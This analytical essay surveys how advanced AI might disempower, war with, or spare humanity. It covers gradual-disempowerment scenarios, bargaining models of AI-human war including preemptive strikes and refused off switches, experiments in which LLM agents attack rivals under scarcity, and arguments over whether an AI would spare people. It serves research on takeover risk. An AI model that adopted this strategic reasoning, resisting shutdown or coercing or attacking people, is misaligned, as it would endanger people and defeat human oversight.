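The comparison with horses is limited because their owners decided how many to breed and when to send one to slaughter, while humans decide for themselves whether to have children. Humans also own property, vote and can organize. Horse numbers fell largely because owners didn't breed replacements, so the decline is a better model of a dwindling population than of mass starvation. Three accounts of how AI could slowly displace people offer possible explanations of how humans might lose these advantages.

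### Companies that outgrow their owners

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Andrew Critch (2021) imagines a "production web" of automated companies. It begins with software that can do a manager's job. Companies that use it make decisions faster, and the rest must copy them or fall behind. Automated companies in mining, construction, property and utilities increasingly trade with one another, until together they can make everything they need. They replace their last human workers, who receive generous payoffs.

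For a time, people are delighted, because goods are plentiful and cheap. Regulators cannot follow what the companies are doing, and competition law gives them little to act on, since it looks for harm to consumers. By the time everyone realizes that the companies' goals do not include human survival, people depend on the companies for basic needs and cannot shut them down. The companies then gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines do not. (Farmland would go long before oxygen. Burning all the known fossil fuel on Earth would use up only a small part of the oxygen in the air.)

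Critch tells several versions of this story. In one, engineers lose their jobs before managers do, and in another, banks automate as well, but all the versions end the same way. The cause is pressure to produce rather than any particular company, so if one company were stopped, another would take its place.

The story is least convincing about the shareholders. They also need food and air, so a company whose AI did what they wanted would not destroy the land that feeds them. If the AI ignores what they want, then misaligned AI causes the disaster, and competition only explains why companies gave it so much control.

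Protecting people would not necessarily ruin a company either. Suppose one group of companies reinvests all its income and another spends a tenth of its income on human needs. If each group's growth rate is proportional to the share of income it reinvests, the second group will be about 4,000 times richer by the time the first is 10,000 times richer. The second group's share of total wealth will have shrunk, but it will have plenty to keep people alive, provided the first group respects its property.

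Critch has replied that alignment is a matter of degree. An automated chief executive might at first consult the board often. The board would then notice that these meetings made the company slower than its rivals and tell the AI to act without them. Every board would want the others to stop doing this, but none could stop alone without falling behind. Small advantages could also add up until a country that allowed full automation threatened one that did not.

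This explains well how owners could lose track of their companies, but it explains less well why they would fail to agree on a limit once food was running short, when every board and government would have the same urgent reason to act. The story therefore works only if they have lost the power to intervene by then. In 2021, Critch estimated at least a 10% chance that rival societies would give up control in this way until humanity died out, and at most about a 3% chance that a single AI would take over the world.

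### States that no longer need their citizens

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives reasons to doubt that a government would step in where shareholders failed. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these systems cannot run without human work. Labour receives about 60% of American national income, and consumer spending accounts for about 70% of it. A state needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so it has reason to educate people and keep them reasonably content.

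AI would weaken this dependence. Companies would earn profits from machines, and states would collect taxes from those companies. With automated police and armies, a government would no longer worry that its soldiers might refuse an order. At first people might lose influence but stay rich. Later, AI systems could outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, and companies could stop maintaining the supply chains that only humans need. Each step can happen because somebody finds it profitable or convenient, and Kulveit and colleagues do not assume that any AI plots against people.

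Kulveit and colleagues also see a danger in the government payments that are supposed to replace wages. These payments would solve the economic problem, but they would make people depend on the state just as the state came to depend less on their taxes. The paper cites rentier states, which are funded by income such as oil revenue and can therefore be less responsive to their citizens. Qatar is usually counted among them, so it can illustrate both the comfort of living on government payments and the political weakness that may come with it.

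This argument depends on a stronger link between being needed and being looked after than actually exists. Rich countries spend heavily on pensioners and on people too disabled to work, although pensioners have votes and working relatives. Norway has remained a democracy through half a century of large oil revenues, but it was a democracy before it found oil, and its government still relies on human workers and officials. These cases show that institutions can survive when a state depends somewhat less on its people, but nobody has seen what happens when a state needs none of them.

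Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, disputes the assumption that people would let this happen. He objects that *Gradual Disempowerment* includes only feedback that makes matters worse and leaves out the conflict and organized resistance that large social changes usually provoke. People respond to what they expect as well as to what has already happened, so fear of AI could change its course long before machines replaced most workers.

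Kulveit and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. Companies that profit from AI could use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which would make resistance harder each year. Automation might also seem good for workers at first. In a simple simulation in their paper, based on work by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages rise for a while and then collapse before automation is complete. People who waited for their pay to fall before they organized might find that strikes no longer put pressure on anyone.

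Jedlička's criticism makes a smooth, unopposed decline less likely, but it is less reassuring about the death toll. He expects resistance to bring major social conflict, and people might lose. Serious opposition would also give an AI or a government a motive to kill that it lacked while everyone stayed passive.

### Kind AIs and their successors

Raymond Arnold, who works on the online forum LessWrong, argued in 2025 that people would probably die out even if the first powerful AIs were fairly kind. He grants that AI develops smoothly, that defences against dangerous machines work well for a time, and that the AIs set the Earth aside for humans, under something like property rights. He considers these assumptions too optimistic and makes them for the sake of argument. His reasoning then runs as follows:

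1. AIs can copy and modify themselves, so there are soon many lineages with different goals.
2. At least one lineage wants to expand as fast as it can.
3. Lineages that expand faster end up with more resources and more descendants, while concern for humans brings no such advantage and gradually disappears.
4. The solar system runs out of unclaimed matter and energy.
5. No authority is strong enough to protect the Earth, and somebody takes it.

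Arnold guesses that most biological humans would be gone 10 to 80 years after AI took off. Some might have died, and others might have copied their minds into computers or left for deep space. A few decades could be long enough for digital minds to evolve, because they could go through many generations and thousands of years of thought in that time. Arnold compares the Earth's protected status to that of the land held by Native Americans, whom the expanding United States repeatedly pushed onto worse ground.

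The third step depends on how AIs reproduce. Animals cannot stop their offspring from varying, but a program can make exact copies of itself and check them for changes. AIs that cared about people could foresee the problem and agree to stop any lineage that threatened to expand without limit. Arnold accepts that this would work but doubts they would do it in time, because even a year's delay might allow so many generations that the AIs that still cared about people would no longer be the strongest.

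Sparing the Earth would also barely slow an AI lineage's growth, because the planet receives less than one two-billionth of the Sun's light. Selection would therefore remove this limited restraint only slowly. But Arnold's argument could still hold, because a single lineage without such restraint would be enough to threaten the Earth if nobody could stop it. The Earth's safety would then depend less on how kind most AIs were than on whether the kind ones stayed strong enough to protect it.

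## When competitors start killing

Between March 2022 and April 2023, a wolf pack near Anchorage, Alaska, killed three wolverines and ate none of them. Young, Saalfeld and colleagues (2023) attributed the deaths to the pack in *Interspecific killing of wolverines by one wolf pack*, using data from GPS collars on five of its wolves and all three wolverines. Wolverines eat much the same food as wolves and often scavenge from their kills. One of the dead wolverines lay about 300 metres from a moose carcass surrounded by signs of wolves.

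Young and colleagues cannot be certain of the motive, but they think the wolves were probably defending food and territory and removing a competitor. At the local density, an area the size of the pack's territory would hold only about three wolverines, so even a few such killings matter. A species that competes with another for food can therefore also be as deadly to it as a predator.

### Killing among competing species

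Interspecific killing, as ecologists use the term, is when an animal kills a possible competitor from another species without eating it. It is common among carnivores. *Predator becomes prey* (Hatfield, Parmuntoro and colleagues, 2024) cites a 1999 review by Palomares and Caro for 97 documented pairings among mammalian carnivores, although many of the records omit whether the killer ate its victim. Another review, *Lethal interactions among forest-grouse predators are numerous, motivated by hunger and carcasses* (Waggershauser, Ruffino and colleagues, 2021), found 44 lethal pairings among just 12 groups of European birds and mammals.

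Killing is more likely when two species eat the same things. Waggershauser and colleagues link killing among competitors to hunger and, in mammals, to disputes over carcasses. Hatfield and colleagues describe a different case, in which martial eagles in Kenya killed nine lion cubs. This was ordinary predation, since eagles and lions hunt different prey and the eagles ate most of the cubs.

Relative size matters too. According to *Dietary partitioning of Australia's two marsupial hypercarnivores*, ecologists expect the most killing when the larger predator is two to five times the size of the smaller one. A wolf weighs about three times as much as a wolverine. An opponent of equal size could injure the attacker, while a much smaller animal usually eats different food. But these conditions do not guarantee violence. Tasmanian devils outweigh spotted-tailed quolls by a margin within this range,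 and the same study found significant amounts of quoll fur in only four samples of devil droppings. (Devils may also kill quolls without eating them, which droppings would not reveal.)

Biologists know much less about how such killing affects the victims' populations. Of the 44 European pairings, killing reduced the victim's population in three and did not in another three. Nobody had examined the effect in the other 38.

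The Argentine ant, which people have accidentally carried from South America to most other continents, competes by fighting. Its workers find food quickly, drive native ants away from it and raid their nests. An Argentine ant often loses a one-on-one fight with a native ant, but its colonies win through numbers. Neighbouring nests tolerate one another over large areas, so they lose few workers to fighting each other. In much of coastal California, most of the native ants that forage above ground have disappeared from the places the Argentine ant has invaded, though they survive elsewhere. Copies of one AI system might also avoid fighting one another, which would give them an advantage over people, who divide into rival countries and companies.

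### When an attack can succeed

The basic competition equations describe species that harm each other only by using shared resources. Affili, Dipierro and colleagues (2020), in *Civil Wars*, added an attacker that chooses how aggressive to be:

du/dt = u(1 − u − v) − acu

dv/dt = ρv(1 − u − v) − au

- u is the attacker's population and v the defender's, each as a fraction of the total the environment can support.
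- a is the attacker's level of aggression.
- c is the attacker's own losses for each loss it inflicts.
- ρ (rho) is the defender's growth rate divided by the attacker's.

Without attacks, the two populations fill the environment and then coexist, because each individual on either side uses the same amount of resources. With attacks, one side almost always dies out. The attackers seek out their victims, so the defender's losses, au, depend on the number of attackers and not on how often the two sides happen to meet. A shrinking defender population is therefore no harder to find, and it can die out in a finite time.

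If both sides grow equally fast, the attacker wins when u is greater than cv. An attacker that loses two of its own for each defender it kills must start with more than twice the defender's numbers. Fighting subtracts the same amount, acu, from u and from cv, and crowding changes both by the same percentage, so whichever starts larger stays larger and the other runs out first. More aggression does not change the winner. An attacker that starts below the threshold exterminates itself. A very aggressive attacker shrinks throughout the war, even when it has plenty of room to grow.

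The result changes if the defender replaces its losses more slowly. Affili and colleagues' formulas imply that, in an environment the two sides already fill, the attacker can win if u is greater than ρcv. Suppose the attacker loses two of its own for every defender it kills but grows ten times as fast. It can win with just over a fifth of the defender's numbers (0.1 × 2), provided it fights slowly enough to replace its losses. This is worrying for people because factories could produce machines much faster than people can have and raise children.

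The model is too simple to forecast such a war. Its defender cannot strike first or bomb the attacker's factories. The fighting also leaves the environment undamaged, so an attacker that wins ends up with everything. The model therefore shows when an attack would succeed, but gives little evidence about whether a rational attacker would prefer it to peace.

### Why a resource-seeking AI might attack people

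Unlike a native plant competing with a weed, people can plan against a resource-seeking AI. They can switch it off, block its expansion or build another AI to compete with it, which would make them more dangerous to it than wolverines are to wolves. The AI may therefore have a reason for strategic killing even if nobody is using anything it needs.

But an AI could sometimes remove a threat without killing. If it controlled the chip factories, it could prevent people from building a rival. It might also need to kill only those who could build one or who commanded weapons, perhaps thousands instead of billions. Mass killing makes more sense if the AI cannot tell who is dangerous, or if it needs to cause general disorder to win. This fits Redwood Research's point that mass killing would mainly help an AI without overwhelming strength.

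### Why both sides would usually gain from a deal

Most conflicts of interest do not end in war, because war destroys things that both sides want. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Goldstein applies this reasoning to AI using the bargaining model, a standard theory of war in political science. In this model, two parties want shares of the same resources, and if they fight, the winner takes whatever is left.

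Let p be the AI's chance of winning and d the fraction of the resources that war would destroy. On average, fighting would leave the AI with p(1 − d) of the resources and people with (1 − p)(1 − d). With even odds and a fifth of the resources destroyed, each side expects 40%, so both do better under any peaceful division that gives each more than that. In general, both sides do better with peace if people's share is between (1 − p)(1 − d) and 1 − p(1 − d). The gap between these limits is always d, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal.

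| AI's chance of winning | Resources destroyed by war | People's share under a deal |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 40% to 60% |
| 90% | 20% | 8% to 28% |
| 90% | 5% | 9.5% to 14.5% |
| 99.9% | 1% | 0.1% to 1.1% |

This is a good reason to doubt that opposed goals alone would lead to war, and it applies even if the AI does not care about people at all. An AI that wanted only to make paperclips would still prefer a deal to fighting if the deal yielded more paperclips.

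Goldstein nevertheless thinks war would be a serious risk, because the model predicts peace only if the two sides roughly agree about who would win and can trust each other to keep the bargain.

### How a deal could fail

Suppose war would destroy a fifth of the resources. The AI believes it has a 70% chance of winning, so it will not accept less than 56% of the resources. People believe they have a 60% chance, so they will not accept less than 48%. These demands add up to 104%, and no division can satisfy both.

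Goldstein gives several reasons to expect such disagreements. Multiple-choice test scores reveal little about how an AI would fight, and there has been no war between AI and people to learn from. People may overrate their chances because they assume that machines will always obey. Either side may also bluff. A demonstration of strength could correct a false belief, but it might cause serious damage or expose a weapon that works only by surprise.

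Shifting power can cause a war even when both sides know the odds. Suppose there are two periods, each with resources worth 1, and a war destroys a fifth of them. People have a 90% chance of winning if they fight now, but only 10% if they wait. Winning now secures both periods, so fighting now is worth 1.44 to them (0.9 × 0.8 × 2). If they wait, they get at most 1 in the first period, when the AI gives them everything. In the second, the AI can expect 0.72 from fighting (0.9 × 0.8), so it doesn't have to leave them more than 0.28. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1.28 to them, which is less than fighting now.

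Both sides would do better if the AI could commit to giving people a total of 1.5, but nothing would make it keep that commitment once it was stronger. An AI that expected people to attack before it grew stronger might attack first. Goldstein compares this with Israel's attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, which aimed to stop a rival from becoming more powerful.

Some concessions are dangerous because they change who is stronger. If an AI accepted an off switch, or people allowed it to improve itself, the side that conceded would lose the means to make the other keep the bargain. Compromise does not solve the problem, since even a limited right to self-improvement makes the AI stronger before the next negotiation.

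Goldstein also expects a war with AI to be hard to limit. Enemies can sometimes limit a war without an agreement by keeping to boundaries both recognize, such as a coastline or the line between soldiers and civilians. Each spares the other's cities partly to protect its own. An AI might have no civilians or cities to protect, and its data centres might stand inside human cities. A conflict that began over a few power stations could then kill far more people than either side needed to.

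His remedies include measuring AI capabilities better, limiting how fast they grow, and giving AI systems property and contract rights so that they could gain more from trade. Better measurement seems the least controversial, because it would help even if the AI did not want to fight.

### How bad the terms could be

Most of humanity could starve even under a peaceful settlement. In the last row of the table, the AI is almost certain to win and would lose little by fighting, so people can obtain at most 1.1% of the resources. If the resources in dispute are the Earth's land, of which some 11% is now under crops, people would get an area about a tenth the size of present cropland. At present yields, that would feed roughly a tenth of the world's population.

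People could get better terms by making war more damaging to the AI, for example by threatening to destroy data centres and power stations. The threat would have to be credible, and an AI with enough backup sites could ignore it.

The outlook is better if the resources in dispute include the rest of the solar system. Even 1% of that would be enormous, and people could give up their claim to it in return for keeping the Earth's farmland. But an AI would probably want the Earth's resources most at the beginning, when it had no factories anywhere else. It would have to accept slower growth at first to avoid a war. How much growth it would lose depends on how fast it could move into space.

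Goldstein limits his analysis to AI systems with roughly human-level power. A person who steps on an anthill does not negotiate with the ants, because the ants can do almost no harm in return. Likewise, in the model, the range of possible deals shrinks to nothing as the losses from war approach zero.

### Whether equal strength is the most dangerous

One view holds that deliberate conflict between AI and people is most likely when they are about equally strong, while AI is most likely to kill people as a side effect when it is far stronger. Loggers might shoot an orangutan that attacked their camp, but they pay no attention to the insects that die when they clear the forest.

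The claim about a vast gap is plausible. An AI has no strategic reason to kill people who cannot hinder it, but its industry could still destroy their food supply. The claim about equal strength is less convincing. Carnivores are most likely to kill rivals they clearly outmatch, and in the bargaining model a deal is possible at any balance of power. A war between equals may well be longer and more destructive, but that gives both sides more reason to avoid it.

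Near-equality is dangerous mainly because each side can easily believe it would win. Around that point, a declining side is also about to lose its chance of winning if the other keeps growing stronger. The danger could begin well before the sides are equal, as in the example where people attack while they have a 90% chance of winning. It could also last long after people had lost any real chance of winning, because they could still do great harm to a much stronger opponent with a few nuclear weapons or a laboratory capable of training a rival AI.

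Humans have deliberately killed much weaker species that caused them trouble. Between 1888 and 1909, Tasmania's government paid more than 2,000 bounties on the thylacine, a marsupial predator that farmers blamed for killing sheep. The last known thylacine died in a zoo in 1936. Disease and habitat loss may also have contributed to the species' extinction. People also eradicated smallpox, a virus with no intelligence, because it was deadly.

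Whether the stronger side kills the weaker therefore depends on whether the harm the weaker side could do exceeds what the stronger side would lose by killing it. Both fall as an AI grows stronger, and the theory doesn't determine which falls faster. An AI that could kill everyone with little loss to itself might do so to remove a very small risk.

A sudden jump in AI power could leave people with no time to resist, making them more likely to die as a by-product of the AI's pursuit of resources. Gradual growth would keep both sides in the dangerous range for longer, but it would also give people more chances to stop the AI or reach an agreement with it. Goldstein cites work by the political scientist James Fearon showing that rational opponents can often bargain their way through a gradual shift in power, which makes slow growth look safer overall.

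### Experiments with agents under scarcity

Researchers have begun to test whether language models attack one another when resources run short. The agents in these experiments compete with other agents, not people, so the results are only indirect evidence of how an AI would treat humans.

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, adapted Sugarscape, a simulation in which agents gather food on a grid. Their agents used energy at every step and died when it ran out. The researchers told each agent that it could move, share energy, reproduce, or kill another agent and take its energy, but did not tell it to survive. In the harshest test, two agents started side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. Each agent used one unit per step if it stood still and two if it moved.

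| Model | Trials with an attack | Same test, described as a game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 16.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% |

One of the attacking agents told its victim, "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack." Claude 3.5 Haiku, by contrast, gave energy away in 83.3% of trials.

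These figures look more precise than they are. Masumori and Ikegami do not give the number of trials, but every percentage is a multiple of one-sixth, which suggests six per condition. GPT-4o would then have gone from five attacks in six trials to one in six when its instructions included an extra sentence describing it as a player in a simulation game. Masumori and Ikegami think this shows that the original attacks reflected a real survival instinct. It could equally mean that the model was continuing the kind of story its instructions suggested. They also conclude that larger models are more aggressive, but GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked. All eight models are now well behind the best available, so the attack rates are a poor guide to current systems.

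More scarcity did not lead to more violence in *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (Pasichnyk, 2026). Sixteen agents, all running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, gathered food, traded and fought on a small grid. When each agent needed two units of food per turn, the two runs had 76 and 85 attacks. When each needed seven, there were 19, mostly because the agents starved so quickly that the game ended after 20 turns instead of 60. As a share of all actions, attacks fell only from about 12% to 9%. Trade peaked when each agent needed five units.

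In another version, food was easy to get and the agents competed to reproduce. No agent attacked, but Pasichnyk ran this version only once and also changed the grid and the available actions. Claude models attacked often in Pasichnyk's main experiment and never in Masumori and Ikegami's two-agent test, which suggests that an agent's aggression depends heavily on the details of its situation and on the exact model.

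In *The Energy Society*, Hansen, Tonini and Torrielli (2026) let five small models sabotage their rivals. The agents earned energy by answering exam questions and used it whenever they generated text. An agent could use a small amount of energy, 10 units, to make one question worthless to anyone who answered it. Even when told to maximize their own energy, only one of the five agents used sabotage, four times in total. Sabotage did not directly benefit the saboteur, so the experiment shows little gratuitous hostility but does not show what the agents would have done if they had gained from harming a rival.

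*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that built industry and armies while using up a shared biosphere. An agent with a larger army could seize a neighbour's industry. When agents could see their neighbours' strength, they attacked more often, yet more of them coexisted and more of the biosphere survived. Announcing attacks in advance lowered the risk of extinction without suppressing conflict, even though some agents lied about their plans. These results complicate Goldstein's argument about information, because knowing an opponent's strength can prevent a war that both sides expect to win, but it can also help an attacker find a weak target.

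Competition can also produce bad outcomes when no agent can attack. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) had seven very small language models repeatedly decide whether to use a shared resource, such as a set of charging points, that could serve between one and six of them. The models didn't know its capacity or how many others there were. Johnson added software that let them learn from results and form groups. When the resource could serve only one agent, the grouped agents overloaded it 91.5% of the time. Learning and variety among the agents made overloads more common when capacity was below about half the number of agents, and nearly eliminated them when capacity was well above that.

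The paper's title claims more than the experiment shows. The simplest agents, which did best under scarcity, flipped a coin whose odds Johnson had already matched to the capacity, while the more sophisticated agents had to guess. The models' small size may be a lesser limitation, because Johnson reports that larger commercial models did even worse in the same kind of game. In practice, hospital devices or cars from different makers could overload a channel or junction that people depend on, even though none was trying to keep the others out.

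## What could lead a resource-seeking AI to spare people

If an AI is too powerful for people to threaten and no court can bind it, deals and property rights give people little protection. It might still leave them alive because it needs their work, because sparing them would use almost none of its resources, or because its developers limited what it would do.

### While AI still needs people

Richards and colleagues argue that a superintelligent AI, meaning one better than people at almost any cognitive task, would try to preserve humanity because AI and people depend on each other. They compare its need for people to people's need for plants that make oxygen.

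They accept that this protection would end if machines ran the whole supply chain, because an AI might then decide people were unnecessary and kill them. In 2023 they thought this unlikely for the foreseeable future, because robotics was advancing much more slowly than software and each major step towards full automation would give people a chance to intervene.

An AI that depended on people would have reason to look after the people whose work it used, but not necessarily anyone else. People depend on plants in a similar way. They cannot live without plants and look after the ones they use, yet they have cleared about a third of the world's forests.

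Robots could do very little of that work in late 2026. *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* (Sellers, 2026) cites an estimate by the market researcher IDC that manufacturers shipped nearly 25,000 humanoid robots in the first half of the year, more than five times as many as a year earlier. Only about 30% went to real work, and most of the others went to laboratories, schools, exhibitions and centres that collect training data. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) counts just over 22,000, of which about 4,000 went to manufacturing (13%) and warehousing (5%).

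The robots in use mostly perform one task in one controlled area. At a warehouse in Georgia, Agility Robotics' Digit has moved more than 100,000 plastic crates, which Sellers calls a small volume for a large distribution centre. At a BMW plant in South Carolina, Figure AI's robots loaded more than 90,000 metal parts in 11 months before the company retired them. The research firm Gartner expects fewer than 20 companies to put humanoids into full production in factories or supply chains by the end of 2028.

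Some companies have larger plans. Tesla has begun building its Optimus robot in California and could start shipping it to customers in 2027 (Owens, 2026, *Tesla begins humanoid production in California*). Elon Musk told investors that it would take at least a year to reach 20,000 robots a week, or about a million a year. The logistics company GXO may put up to 1,000 of Apptronik's humanoids in its warehouses over four years if trials succeed (Robotics & Automation News, 2026, *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots*).

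In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree about how long AI will need people. Cotra calls an AI population self-sufficient if it could keep growing after every human had died, and she thinks one will more likely than not exist within ten years. Lee, a journalist who covers AI, gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years, and his median estimate is fifty years.

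Cotra suspects that robots mainly lack the intelligence to use the bodies they already have, so better AI could soon make them useful. Lee thinks the bodies are also inadequate, because robot hands lack the touch and fine control of human ones, and a robot that breaks down every week costs too much to repair.

Lee also points out that much industrial knowledge exists only in workers' heads. If everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra answers that companies have a strong financial reason to train AI on this knowledge, and that a capable enough AI could work out the rest by trial and error.

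Lee said a rapid rise in the number of humanoid robots, even mediocre ones, would be a sign he was wrong. The 2026 shipments look like the start of such a rise, although most of the robots are not doing useful work. IDC expects annual shipments to exceed 750,000 by 2030, which implies they will roughly double every year. If shipments kept doubling, manufacturers would have built more than 30 million robots by the end of 2035.

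Cotra guesses that today's AI needs the labour of tens of millions of people. Even if the true figure were 500 million, to allow for the farmers, doctors and others who support those workers, more than seven billion people would still be doing nothing that the AI required. But the AI could hardly kill them without losing the workers it did need, who have families and could refuse to work. This protection weakens as the number of workers it needs falls. Cotra notes that once an AI needed only hundreds or thousands of people, it might find enough who would help willingly or whom it could coerce.

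In the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra adds that an AI that killed the last human before becoming self-sufficient would eventually stop running. It might take over the world well before it was self-sufficient and keep people for their labour. An AI's dependence on human workers therefore protects people better against extinction than against loss of control. Cotra also expects a period in which nobody can tell whether the few remaining human workers are replaceable, so people might not notice that they had passed the last of Richards and colleagues' checkpoints.

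### How little it would cost to spare people

An AI that had no use for people might still lose little by sparing them. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimates that keeping them alive would probably delay the AI's industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. He puts the loss at well under a billionth of the resources that AI systems could eventually reach.

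Delaying reduces the resources an AI can obtain because the expansion of the universe is carrying galaxies out of reach. A probe that left now at almost the speed of light could eventually reach galaxies that are currently up to about 16 billion light years away. Each year of delay shortens that distance by about one light year, which removes roughly one five-billionth of the reachable volume.

Greenblatt thinks the AI could expand at full speed until it had enough industry to build shelters, pause while it moved people into them, and then resume expanding. It could also preserve the Earth by doing more of its early growth in space. He expects this to delay the AI longer, but by less than three years and probably less than one. Keeping people only as uploads (digital copies of their brains) might take as little as a trillionth of the AI's resources.

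These fractions are tiny only for an AI that plans to use much of the reachable universe. If an AI's goals concerned the Earth, or it expected to stay in the solar system for a long time, preserving farmland and mild weather for people would mean giving up a far larger share of what it wanted.

### Why a low price may not be enough

Eliezer Yudkowsky objects that an AI will not give up even a tiny amount of resources for something it doesn't want. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he imagines an AI that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors. To leave a gap for the Earth, it would have to give up about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's energy. He compares the AI to Bernard Arnault, who does not give $77 to everyone who would like it, even though $77 is the same fraction of his $170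 billion fortune.

Nate Soares makes a similar point in *But why would the AI kill us?*. He adds that an AI could kill people without touching the Earth, because the planet would freeze if solar collectors blocked all its sunlight.

Yudkowsky's example of the billionaire Bernard Arnault is awkward because Arnault has given around $100 million to charity, as commenters on the LessWrong copy of *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* pointed out. One added that people would be asking to keep something they already had, which is easier to grant than a gift. But Yudkowsky's claim is only that having plenty of resources does not make anyone spend them on a goal they do not have. He accepts that an AI that wanted people alive could easily spare the resources to keep them alive.

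That is a good answer to anyone who thinks people will be safe merely because space is large, but it does not answer Greenblatt, who agrees that an AI with no motive to spare people would let them die. The two disagree about whether an AI would have any such motive.

### Whether an AI would care a little

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in a reply to *But why would the AI kill us?* that it would be surprising if an AI were completely indifferent to humans. Human societies willingly spend much more than a trillionth of their income, or about $100 a year, on the environment, on strangers and even on treating fictional characters well. Minds seem to acquire their preferences messily, so Christiano sees no good reason to be confident that an AI would have no concern for the civilization that created it.

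Humans are only one example, and evolution shaped them in conditions that AI training does not repeat. But AI systems learn from human writing, and developers reward them for behaving kindly. This training may make them care about people or only act as if they do, and the difference might not show until they no longer need human approval.

Soares thinks that making an AI care even slightly about people, in a way that would last as it became more capable, is almost as hard as aligning it completely. He finds it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something resembling humans, but it might replace people with a version it liked better. He compares this to humans who set out to preserve nature and end up redesigning it so that wild animals no longer suffer.

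This possibility is a problem for Christiano's argument, but it may not be the usual result of slight concern. Someone who wants to help people on their own terms will normally stop if those people say the help is as bad as death. An AI would need this kind of concern, which an interest in humans as objects would not provide.

People's treatment of other species gives some support to both sides. They spend more than $100 billion a year on protecting nature, about a thousandth of world income and vastly more than the share Greenblatt's argument requires. They also continue to drive species extinct, but saving a species often means giving up valuable land, which can cost far more than a billionth of what people have. The record is therefore consistent with Greenblatt's view that slight concern is enough when acting on it takes few enough resources.

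Greenblatt gives slightly more weight to the possibility that somebody else might offer the AI something in return for keeping people alive. This could be an alien civilization the AI met later, or a distant one it could never contact, if each side could predict what the other would do and acted accordingly (which philosophers call acausal trade). Soares accepts that aliens might trade for stored copies of human brains, but he does not think this is what people have in mind when they ask whether an AI would leave them alone. A trading partner might also want only the copies, and the AI would then have no reason to keep the bodies.

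A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay suggested that an AI might spare its creators to show other AIs that it could be trusted. Others doubted that this would work. Mercy towards someone who cannot retaliate may be weak evidence of how an AI would treat its equals, and might even make the AI look easy to exploit.

### A slight preference or a slight share

A commenter on Redwood Research's notes objected that an AI that cared a little about people would not therefore devote a small share of its resources to them. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the fruit budget on apples. A billionth of the AI's resources might be an entire galaxy, and the AI might have thousands of uses for a galaxy that it preferred to keeping people alive.

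Greenblatt replied that the commenter was describing a slight preference, whereas he meant a willingness to give up a small share of whatever one has. The difference is easier to see with invented figures. Two AIs can each reach a billion galaxies, and sparing people would cost each of them one galaxy:

- The first AI values human survival as much as a thousandth of a galaxy. It refuses, because the price is a thousand times too high.
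- The second AI is willing to spend a millionth of its resources on people. That is a thousand galaxies, so it pays the price and hardly notices.

If the universe were ten times larger, each AI would lose ten galaxies to the same delay. The second would have ten times the resources and would still accept the loss, but the first would have even less reason to. A larger universe therefore makes the Earth's position worse if the AI has only a slight preference, fixed in size, for sparing it.

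The commenter thought only the first kind of concern was natural for an advanced AI. Humans may think in shares because they have trouble grasping large numbers, and an AI that made the same mistake would be worse at most things. Greenblatt answered that people care about more than the final arrangement of matter. Even fairly strict utilitarians, who judge actions by their total consequences, would probably not kill everyone on a planet to gain one more galaxy. He conceded that an AI that cared only about the final arrangement would have no reason to keep humans, who merely happened to be using the matter first.

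Whether a resource-seeking AI would spare people depends on whether it weighs harm to them against its other goals or follows a rule against harming those who already exist. Such a rule could protect people even if the AI got the numbers right. Current language models seem to follow rules like this, as when GPT-4o refused the cancer research in Thorstad's imaginary case, but nobody knows whether an AI that could rewrite its own goals would keep following the rules.

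An AI could have many other slight preferences about the Earth, such as making the planet beautiful, curing its diseases or saving its ecosystems. Some of these aims might be easier to achieve without people. If the AI cared about every animal as much as about humans, protecting them all would take far more resources than protecting humans alone. Greenblatt replies that the AI could do almost anything it liked with the Earth and still keep people alive somewhere else.

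### When slight concern would fail

Greenblatt describes several conditions under which even the right kind of concern would not save people, one of which is impatience. If an AI valued everything 5% less for each year it had to wait, it would lose about 0.4% of what it wanted from a month's delay, hundreds of millions of times the roughly one part in 60 billion that a patient AI would lose. But Greenblatt notes that an impatient AI would have less to gain from a long struggle for power and would be more willing to accept a deal that gave it something now.

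A race between AIs could be just as dangerous. Suppose two rivals each double their industry every year, and one pauses for a month to move people to safety. Its industry will then stay about 6% smaller than its rival's, which could decide a war. The pause would barely reduce what the two have in total, but the one that pauses could lose everything to the other. Christiano thinks this kind of conflict is the most likely reason for people to die after an AI takeover.

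The rivals could avoid the problem by agreeing to pause together, if each could check that the other had stopped. Soares does not expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI would probably gain a decisive lead. Such a lead would remove the pressure to hurry, but people's survival would depend entirely on what that AI wanted.

An AI that cares slightly about people could also neglect to act on that concern. People and organizations rarely get round to their least important aims, even those that need few resources, because each takes some attention to plan and carry out. Greenblatt thinks an AI running an enormous industrial expansion might be better at pursuing minor aims. He considers neglect plausible but unlikely.

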